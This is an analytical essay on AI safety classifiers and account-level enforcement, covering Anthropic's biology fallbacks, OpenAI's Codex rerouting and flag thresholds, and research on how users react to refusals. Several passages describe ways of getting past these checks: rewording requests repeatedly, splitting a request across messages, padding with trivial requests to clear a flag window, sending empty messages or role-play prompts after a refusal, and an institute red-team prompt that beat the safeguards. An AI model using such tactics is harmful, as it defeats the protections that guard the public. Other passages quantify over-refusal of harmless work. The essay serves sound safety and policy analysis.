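The biology figure dates from August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic didn't want to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it learned to tell the two apart more precisely.

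It therefore set a wide "safety margin", a range of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. This is different from the margin of a single input. It also isn't a dead band, because decisions inside the range don't depend on earlier ones.

In the earlier noise model, an input two standard deviations from the threshold had a 37% chance of at least one unusual decision in 20 tries. An attacker who rewords a dangerous request 20 times has that same chance of getting through if the request's true score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 cuts the chance to below 0.1%, but this safety margin moves the instability to harmless requests with true scores around 0.40, which now get unpredictable decisions.

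To narrow the range, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what it blocks, and described harmless uses in detail. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now get Fable's own answers to most questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

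False positives may have fallen by more than 85%, because the total number of fallbacks includes requests that Anthropic still wants to block. Suppose 10 of every 100 old fallbacks were dual-use and all 10 remain. If the total falls to 15, the number of harmless requests blocked falls by 94%, from 90 to 5. Anthropic gives no figure for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, so the update's full effect on accuracy is unknown.

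None of this shows that decisions near the new line are steadier. A rule that blocks almost all biology is crude but easy to apply, because it is usually clear whether a question is about biology. The new classifier has to separate a student's question about how viruses enter cells from a researcher's question about how to change that process, and more requests may fall close to that line.

Suppose the old classifier blocked 800 of 1,000 harmless biology questions, and 20 of the 1,000 had true scores within 0.05 of its threshold. The new classifier blocks only 120, but 60 of the 1,000 now have true scores that close to its threshold. If the noise is unchanged, two differently worded versions of one of these borderline questions get different decisions about 41% of the time. False positives therefore fall by 85%, but the number of questions that flip triples, from about 8 to about 25.

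Retraining could also have made flips less common, if it moved most scores further from the threshold or made them less sensitive to wording. To find out, Anthropic would have to give both classifiers reworded versions of the same questions and compare the flip rates.

### Three rules for the same conversation

Here are eight invented scores for one conversation, with three rules for deciding which model answers. "Restrict" means that the more cautious or less capable model answers.

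| Message | Score | Per message, 0.50 | Latch, 0.50 | Two thresholds, 0.50 and 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | allow | allow | allow |
| 2 | 0.55 | restrict | restrict | restrict |
| 3 | 0.45 | allow | restrict | restrict |
| 4 | 0.60 | restrict | restrict | restrict |
| 5 | 0.40 | allow | restrict | restrict |
| 6 | 0.52 | restrict | restrict | restrict |
| 7 | 0.35 | allow | restrict | allow |
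| 8 | 0.20 | allow | restrict | allow |
| **Switches** | | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| **Restricted messages** | | 3 | 7 | 5 |

ChatGPT's routing, as Turley described it, resembles the per-message rule, and Claude's fallback resembles the latch. They are similar only in how long a switch lasts. The companies give no scores or thresholds in their descriptions, and they don't mention hysteresis, the rule in the last column.

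Switching per message is the least restrictive option, since a false alarm affects only one answer. It works well when each message stands on its own, as when someone asks about a toxin and then about dinner, but less well when a concern outlasts the message that revealed it. Someone who writes something alarming in message 2 and "sorry, ignore that" in message 3 may still need careful handling, but the original model would answer message 3. The model, and perhaps the tone, would also change six times in eight messages.

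The latch avoids this alternation. It also makes a dangerous request harder to split into harmless-looking parts, because once one part triggers the check, the weaker model answers the rest. In Claude, the classifiers also protect against this, because they still apply if the user returns to Fable. Staying on Opus mainly saves the user from repeated interruptions.

False alarms do much more harm under a latch, because one early mistake restricts every later answer. Suppose each message in a harmless 20-message conversation has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm. About 9.5% of such conversations would contain at least one restricted answer under either rule. But the average number of restricted answers per conversation would be 0.1 under the per-message rule and about 1.0 under the latch. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't show how many answers came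 from the weaker model. Cutting false alarms by 85% would lower the latch's average to about 0.16, so more precise classifiers are especially important for this design.

With two thresholds, the restriction lasts through the uncertain middle of the conversation and ends without any action by the user. That would suit a temporary concern, such as distress that passes. The result depends on the lower threshold. If that threshold is 0.42 instead of 0.38, the rule lifts the restriction at message 5 and reimposes it at message 6, making four switches in total. If it is 0.30, the restriction lasts until message 8.

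Automatic release also requires the score to fall. If the classifier rereads the whole conversation each time, as Claude's checks do, one dangerous message could keep the score high to the end and prevent release, even with two thresholds. A designer could score only the most recent messages, but then an attacker could spread a request over more messages than the classifier scores at once.

A latch also makes a single borderline message matter more. If message 2 in a conversation has a true score of exactly 0.50 and every other message scores 0.20, a small change of wording decides whether message 2 crosses the threshold. If it doesn't cross, the user gets no restricted answers. If it does, the user gets one with a per-message rule or with two thresholds, and seven with a latch.

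## Restrictions that follow the account at OpenAI

Since February 2026, OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks have attached restrictions to the account, so a few flagged requests can affect later ones that have nothing to do with security. Users can't lift these restrictions by starting a new conversation, though doing so often restores the stronger model when Claude has fallen back to a weaker one.

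### Rerouting in Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, and couldn't rule out that it could automate serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that checks both prompts and answers. A fast classifier picks out material about cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then sorts this material into low-risk work, high-risk work, and plainly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords. OpenAI also keeps a running total of risk for each account, which it describes as "strikes".

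OpenAI had a good reason to look beyond single requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who wants to break into it. A classifier that reads only the request can't tell the two apart, because the words are the same.

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at cyberattacks. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

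The reasoning model was often wrong on difficult cases. OpenAI tested it on borderline requests and on attacks that an earlier version had missed. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were high-risk or harmful. It caught 77.8% of all the high-risk or harmful prompts in the test and 88.8% of such answers. OpenAI had accepted more false positives to catch more attacks. Ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases but also far fewer attacks, so these figures don't show how many everyday flags were mistakes.

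Within a week of the launch, some users found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of the model they had chosen. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan describes Codex suddenly slowing down one afternoon. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs, and an entry from February 12 listed GPT-5.2 as the model behind a reply. OpenAI was still adding a notice to tell users about such switches, which at first appeared only in a test version of its command-line program.

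Another user blamed a bug that wrongly flagged some accounts for cyber abuse, and thought OpenAI had already fixed it. But one user in the thread wrote that the rerouting came back even though they had verified their identity. These posts don't show how many people were affected or how long the fault lasted. OpenAI had said it expected its safeguards to affect only "a very small portion of traffic".

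Complaints continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an April blog post, collects some from the public page where users report problems with Codex. One person was tidying up a user interface, and another was competing in a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff thanked one of these users and said the report would help tune the classifier.

### From rerouting to extra checks and suspensions

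For GPT-5.6, a later family of models, OpenAI used a different restriction. According to OpenAI, a risky-looking request can trigger an extra automated check, which delays the answer and may block it. If an account has recently made many such requests about cybersecurity or biology, the check may run on every request the account sends to two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. A programmer who asked many questions about login security on Monday might therefore wait longer on Tuesday for help with a spreadsheet.

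The extra checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them. While waiting, the user may be able to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these checks. Unlike the February rerouting, this switch happens only if the user chooses it. OpenAI also planned to share the record between products once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, so work in Codex could slow down a conversation in ChatGPT.

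The strictest of the three designs applies to developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's specialist security models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access to the model for seven days, during which requests return an error. A developer who needs access sooner can appeal to customer support.

OpenAI can suspend a whole organization. To avoid this, a company can send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, and OpenAI may then suspend only the person responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, false flags on all users' requests count toward a single total for the organization. If an app has 1,000 users who each make 20 harmless requests a day, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of those requests produces about 200 false flags a day.

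The API rules cover current models, since they name GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on November 5, 2026. The February rerouting no longer exists in its original form for ChatGPT subscribers. By June, OpenAI had withdrawn both models from Codex for them, and a user called KenkoGeek (2026) was asking on the company's developer forum for OpenAI to restore GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra needs stronger safeguards because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. But OpenAI's description of the account-wide checks names only GPT-5.6 models, so it is unclear whether the checks also apply to the general GPT-6 models.

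OpenAI was still acting against accounts in autumn 2026. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* describes warnings and bans among people who used Codex to reverse-engineer their own devices. One user, who had been studying Samsung televisions, lost an account that had cost about $500. On October 26, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering and was working on a fix.

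### How the account remembers

An account-level system has to store both a record of recent flags and the restriction now in force. The record determines when a restriction begins, and the restriction then affects requests that would have passed if judged alone.

In February, the restriction was close to a latch, which holds until something resets it. OpenAI told affected users to verify their identity to get the model back, though according to the blog post, the restriction could also lift with time. The API suspension resembles a dwell time because it lasts for a set period, though an appeal can end it early.

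The GPT-5.6 checks may also have hysteresis. They end only when the temporary period is over and recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria for them. OpenAI doesn't publish how many flags it takes to start or extend the checks. If it takes five flags to start them but only one new flag to extend them, a user has to behave better to leave the checks than to avoid them. If it takes another five to extend them, the system has only one threshold and a timer.

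The difference matters a great deal to people who make many requests, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, that its errors are independent, and that five flags in one day trigger a restriction. For someone who makes *n* harmless requests a day, the chance of reaching the limit is

1 − Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(*n*−*k*),

where the sum runs over *k* from 0 to 4 and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*. A person who makes 200 requests reaches the limit on 5.2% of days. A person who makes 20 reaches it on about 1.4 days in a million. Ten times as many requests make a restriction almost 40,000 times as likely.

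Now suppose that a restriction covers the seven days after any day with five flags. The person with 200 requests is then restricted on

1 − 0.948⁷ ≈ 31%

of days, although 99% of their requests pass the classifier. If a single flag is enough to extend the restriction, it becomes almost permanent. The person with 20 requests a day has a 24% chance of getting through a given week without a flag. The person with 200 has less than one chance in a million.

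### When false flags come together

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A coding agent may work on the same files for hours and send much of the same text with each request, so whatever caused one classifier error can cause another.

Suppose the classifier never flags a person's usual work, but on one day in 50 they work on login code, where it flags half of their requests. The overall false-flag rate is still 1%. A person who makes 20 requests a day now reaches the limit of five flags on about 2% of days, roughly 15,000 times as often as with independent errors. The person who makes 200 requests a day also reaches it on 2% of days, which is less often than with independent errors. When errors cluster this way, how often people reach the limit depends more on the kind of work they do than on how many requests they make.

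Limiting the number of flagged requests is harder on heavy users. OpenAI could limit the share instead, but that would be harder on light users. For example, it might restrict any account that has at least 2.5% of its requests flagged in a day, which is five flags in 200 requests. Someone who makes 20 requests would reach that limit with a single flag, which is 5%. If errors are independent, this would happen on 18% of days, compared with 5.2% for someone who makes 200 requests.

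Counting flags over a person's last 200 requests, however many days those take, would treat each request more equally. It would also avoid the problem in Modgil's monitor, where a score that faded with time penalized agents for working quickly. But an attacker with five flagged requests could then send 300 trivial ones to push all five out of the window, which wouldn't work against a limit on the daily count.

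### Waiting, verification and appeal

Waiting for flags to expire requires no effort from the company and no proof from the user. It works well after an unusual day, such as the one spent on login code, but it doesn't help someone whose everyday work looks suspicious, because new flags replace the expired ones.

Verification adds information that the request doesn't contain. Suppose that 20% of the unverified people who send a certain request mean harm, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the ratio of attackers to honest users is 50 times lower among verified users, the odds fall to 1 to 200, or about 0.5%. An operator who blocks anything above 5% should then block the request from an unverified user and allow it from a verified one, even if the classifier gives it the same score both times.

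OpenAI calls this programme Trusted Access for Cyber. In the thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user complains that it requires government identification and a selfie video. The programme has since become more selective. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive tasks. In the API, approval applies only to a particular person or service, project and model, so a person approved for one project or model may still be restricted on another.

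Verification makes sense for professional network security testers. It is an odd remedy for the person who was tidying up a user interface, because the classifier had misidentified the subject of the work, not the person's intent. Verified users can still lose access. OpenAI keeps monitoring them, and in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one user reports being banned despite having the cyber certification.

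Of the three routes, only an appeal can establish that a flag was wrong, because it requests a review of the particular case. The user may still be unable to avoid the next flag. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes getting a warning about a day after finishing what seemed to be ordinary work on a web service. The developer appealed and explained the project, but the reply didn't identify the prompt or the rule involved. An appeal must also be resolved quickly to help much with a seven-day suspension.

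Users can also mark an individual answer with a thumbs-down. OpenAI says this helps improve its systems but doesn't immediately remove account-level checks. The feedback may help other people later while the person who gave it stays restricted.

### What a record of flags can catch

Account memory is most useful against people who keep trying. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the reasoning model in place to block harmful requests. In about ten hours, its testers wrote a prompt that got past the safeguards for 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests when they could try each one up to 200 times. If every try were equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.75% chance. If each failed try also counted as a flag and five flags suspended the account, an attacker would have less than a 4% chance of succeeding before the suspension. In practice, some requests would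 be easier than others, and an attacker could open more accounts, but a limit on attempts would still remove much of the advantage of retrying.

An account's record can also combine weak evidence from many requests. In the table below, the classifier flags 10% of an attacker's requests, too few to be much use for filtering single requests. The honest users all have an overall false-flag rate of 1%.

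| Person | Requests a day | Days with at least 5 flags | Days with at least 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, independent errors | 20 | 0.00014% | almost none |
| Honest, independent errors | 200 | 5.2% | 0.004% |
| Honest, errors on one day in 50 | 20 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Honest, errors on one day in 50 | 200 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Attacker | 20 | 4.3% | 0.0007% |
| Attacker | 200 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

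If the classifier's errors are independent, raising the limit from five flags to ten almost eliminates mistaken restrictions for the honest heavy user and still catches the busy attacker, the same benefit that comes from averaging several noisy scores. If the errors are clustered, the higher limit doesn't help the honest heavy user, because the classifier flags about 100 of their requests on a bad day. The attacker who makes only 20 requests a day avoids restriction on most days under either limit.

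Honest users may still make up most of the people restricted. If one heavy user in 1,000 is an attacker and errors are independent, a limit of five flags catches that attacker and about 52 honest people on the same day. This makes it important that OpenAI uses human review for some serious cases. But false positives also fill the reviewers' queue, which OpenAI acknowledges can delay the detection of real attackers.

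OpenAI warns that an attacker may be able to divide a campaign into many small steps that each count as low-risk. The number of flags would then stay at zero. Adding up the scores of all the requests might reveal the campaign, since 50 requests that each score slightly below the threshold are more suspicious than one. But that total would also rise for an honest person who works on security every day.

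### Back to single requests

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool". In February it said it planned to replace account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases, because identity verification wouldn't suit everyone.

OpenAI's checks on individual requests add to its account-level restrictions instead of replacing them. A GPT-5.6 request can trigger an extra check because of its own content, but a high volume of flags can still extend the check to the whole account. In the API, OpenAI blocks individual requests from organizations that have arranged for it not to retain their data, and these organizations can also lose access if they pass the thresholds for suspicious activity.

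If the classifier's errors are independent, relying only on single-request checks would mistakenly block about two of the honest person's 200 requests a day. Under the account rule, with a limit of five flags and a seven-day restriction, the same classifier would restrict all their requests on almost a third of days. But with only single-request checks, an attacker whose prompt works once in 130 tries could keep sending it until it worked.

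## How users respond to refusals and inconsistent decisions

Some ordinary users resend a refused prompt, as attackers do, while others give up or try to guess what they did wrong. A refusal can bother them simply because they wanted an answer, or because they know the same request was answered yesterday or for somebody else. Nearly all the research is about how people react to a decision they don't like, and hardly anyone has tested how they react when a system reverses itself.

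### Refusals, explanations and partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of reply to questions that could be harmless or harmful. Each of 480 participants put eight prepared questions to a chatbot, such as how to make a fire without matches, after reading a purpose to imagine. For the fire, it was either a camping trip or the destruction of evidence. They rated each reply from 1 to 7, with these average results:

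| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Refusal alone | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

An explanation made a refusal seem much more open but only a little more satisfying. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable details, came closest to full answers.

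Zheng and colleagues designed these partial answers to look cooperative while staying vague, so the answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Participants still rated them about as transparent as a refusal with an explanation. The ratings therefore don't show whether participants noticed that the chatbot had withheld information, and people who don't notice have no reason to contest the omission.

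Zheng and colleagues' regression implies that people who imagined a malicious purpose were about 0.7 points more satisfied with bare refusals than people who imagined a harmless one. The paper nevertheless concludes that people with a malicious purpose in mind reacted worse to refusals. They were also nearly as satisfied with a full answer as everyone else, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right.

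Explanations for refusals may lose their effect with repetition. In *When AI Says “I Am Unable to Answer”*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people read an AI system's replies to 18 factual questions, of which it refused none, two or four. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with unexplained refusals was 1.2 whether people saw two or four. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals but only to 1.4 among those who saw four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The people who saw four refusals read each of two stock reasons twice, which may have made the reasons less convincing.

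Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Yet their overall opinion of the system was about the same whether it refused zero, two or four times. These refusals concerned missing knowledge, not safety, and no participant asked the same question twice.

### When chance decides who gets a refusal

Ratings in an experiment may not predict what people do with a real chatbot. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used flips in public chat logs as a natural experiment. For example, GPT-4 Turbo received the same story request, word for word, in ten conversations, and it refused nine times and wrote the story once. If random sampling alone decided which conversations got a refusal, comparing what users did next shows the effect of the refusal. Kireyev also compared similar but not identical prompts, adjusting statistically for their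 content, and checked whether the user sent another message.

Thirteen combinations of model and log gave reasonably precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Without the adjustments, the estimated effect would have been much larger, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, the drop was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and many of the users were enthusiasts, so the size of the effect may differ for current products.

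Kireyev's method depends on inconsistent decisions but doesn't measure how people feel about them. Many of the matched prompts were sent twice by the same person, so some users saw both outcomes. But Kireyev doesn't compare them with users who got the same decision each time.

### Explanations and appeals for removed posts

Researchers have studied removed posts for longer than refused prompts. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 people whose Reddit posts had been removed (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason, and 29% expressed frustration. People who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. This is a correlation, and communities that explain their removals may also treat people better in other ways.

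A companion study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), linked explanations to users' later posts and removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, a later paper, reports the result that people who get explanations tend to post more acceptably in the same community afterwards.

There is less evidence that appeals help. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment. None of them led people to rate the automated decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal did. Participants argued about the decision itself in their written appeals, but some also objected to automation and to the inconsistency of the system as a whole, which reviewing a single post doesn't address.

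### The missing experiment

Inconsistency probably does damage of its own. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) treats consistency as a separate part of fair procedure, alongside transparency and having a voice. People can care about all three even when they like the outcome.

The closest experiment on chatbots concerns answers rather than refusals. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people saw a chatbot's repeated replies to one question. Five of them asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The structure of the replies varied but the main answer didn't, and some participants said they still trusted the chatbot for that reason. One had seen the same response ten times and took this to mean that the model was using a reliable source. Five people are too few to establish much, but the reaction is worrying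 because a model can repeat a wrong answer just as consistently.

A better experiment would be easy to run. Every participant would send the same request, and the chatbot would answer half of them and refuse the other half. Within each half, some participants would learn that the chatbot had made the same decision for another user, and the rest that it had made the opposite one. Comparing answers with refusals would show the effect of an unwelcome decision, and comparing matching with opposite decisions would show the effect of inconsistency. The experiment would also show whether people mind inconsistency when it favors them.

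### Retrying, guessing and staying away

There is strong evidence that people retry refused requests. Kireyev had a language model classify more than 3,000 messages that users sent after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request. Another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for instance by giving the chatbot a role to play, compared with 6.5% of messages sent after an answer. Much of the activity that looks like continued interest after a refusal is therefore users retrying the same request.

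Some users got past refusals with even less effort by sending an empty message. In the logs of one GPT-3.5 model, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it often then wrote what it had just refused to write.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict et al., 2026) traced how people revised story requests in WildChat, including across separate conversations. After a refusal, 17% of the next sensitive prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats got past the refusal. Among people who retried both in the same conversation and in a new one, the new conversation worked 28% of the time and the same one 7%, probably because the earlier refusal was still in the model's context there.

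Retrying a refused request probably works less often now. When Jordan repeated refused requests to newer models in 2026, only about 9% of the requests got mixed results. But users still learn from each success that a refusal may not be final.

There is less evidence that people form theories about hidden rules, and most of it comes from interviews and surveys. One person interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok users who break a rule are "not being told what the problem is". Those users have to guess, as do the more than a third of Jhaver's respondents who didn't understand why their posts were removed.

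When decisions flip, users can easily misjudge what changed the outcome. Suppose someone in Deshmukh's logs had added "please" to a refused request and the word had no effect. The new prompt would still have succeeded about 36% of the time, and the user could reasonably have concluded that politeness works. Chatbots' own explanations can also mislead users. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that the reasons chatbots gave for refusing were not always correct.

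Whether people avoid permitted topics after a refusal is much less certain. A user who leaves a conversation may ask about the same subject the next day, or ask another chatbot. Jhaver's respondents were less likely to plan further posts if they had received no explanation, but that finding concerns posting in general. A direct test would compare how often users returned to a subject in the weeks after asking an acceptable question about it, depending on whether they happened to get a refusal or an answer. WildChat records times and approximate user identities, so Kireyev's method could probably be extended to do this.

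Companies also cannot rely on complaints to find mistaken refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that feedback in chat logs was mostly about poor answers, not refusals.

### Disputed decisions under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people a right to an explanation and a right to complain. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to send a user a statement of reasons when they restrict content they consider illegal or against their terms. Restrictions include removing a post, making it less visible, stopping payments for it and suspending an account. The statement must give the facts, the rule, whether the service used automation and how the user can challenge the decision.

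Article 20 covers only online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. They must let people complain free of charge for at least six months, and software alone can't decide the complaint. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small companies are exempt from Article 20 unless their platform is very large.

These rules fit social networks much better than chatbots. Article 20 normally wouldn't cover a chatbot's refusal, because a chatbot doesn't spread a private conversation to the public. Article 17 could apply if a chatbot service counts as hosting and suspends an account, but it covers restrictions on what users provide, not a model's refusals.

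A user who loses an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* describes five such bodies, which together reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions.

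According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. That rate combines automated and human decisions, so it doesn't show how often classifiers' decisions were reversed. It is also a poor guide to decisions that nobody appealed, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

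Independent bodies review an even more selective group of cases. In its first report, Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than three-quarters of decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). Some of these were default rulings in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the content. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with about 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods and services, and it sees signs that platforms apply their own policies badly.

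### What a reversal can mean

A platform may reverse a decision because it was wrong, for example if a classifier mistook a recipe for drug-making instructions. The platform may also have changed its rules since the first decision, in which case both decisions can be right under the rules in force at the time. Sometimes the appeal adds a relevant fact, such as that the user was quoting an insult in order to criticize it. Sometimes only the reviewer has changed, which makes the reversal a flip.

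The Commission's 30% could include many flips. For example, 100 appealed removals might include 10 plain mistakes, which reviewers always reverse, 50 plain violations, which they never reverse, and 40 borderline posts, which they restore half the time. The platform would then reverse 30 removals, of which 10 were plain mistakes and 20 were borderline. The other 20 borderline posts would stay down because their authors got a stricter reviewer.

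A platform could find out how common this is by giving a sample of appealed posts to several reviewers who don't know the earlier decisions. If nearly all of them disagree with the removal, it was probably a mistake. If they split, the post is borderline and another appeal might go the other way. The platform would also have to record which version of its rules applied to each decision.

### How much to tell people

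People can't contest a decision they don't know about, and a vague notice gives them little to argue with. But a notice can also help someone work out where the boundary is, as in the dispute over Claude's hidden safeguards. Improvement followed explanations on Reddit, but *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of 11.8 million moderation events there, points out that it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rules or learned to get round them.

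In chat logs, Kireyev found three times as many attempts to get round safeguards after refusals as after answers. Refusals may not account for all of the difference, because people who make such attempts are also more likely to be refused in the first place. Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83% of the revision histories containing such an attempt, it was already in the first prompt. Most of these users had therefore planned to get round the safeguards before they saw any refusal, at least for that story.

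The risk also depends on what the notice contains. To appeal, a user needs to know which content the system restricted and which rule applied. They don't need the exact score or the threshold, which would help an attacker much more than those details by showing whether each rewording gets closer to passing. Article 17 requires platforms to state the facts and the rule, but not to publish their scores.
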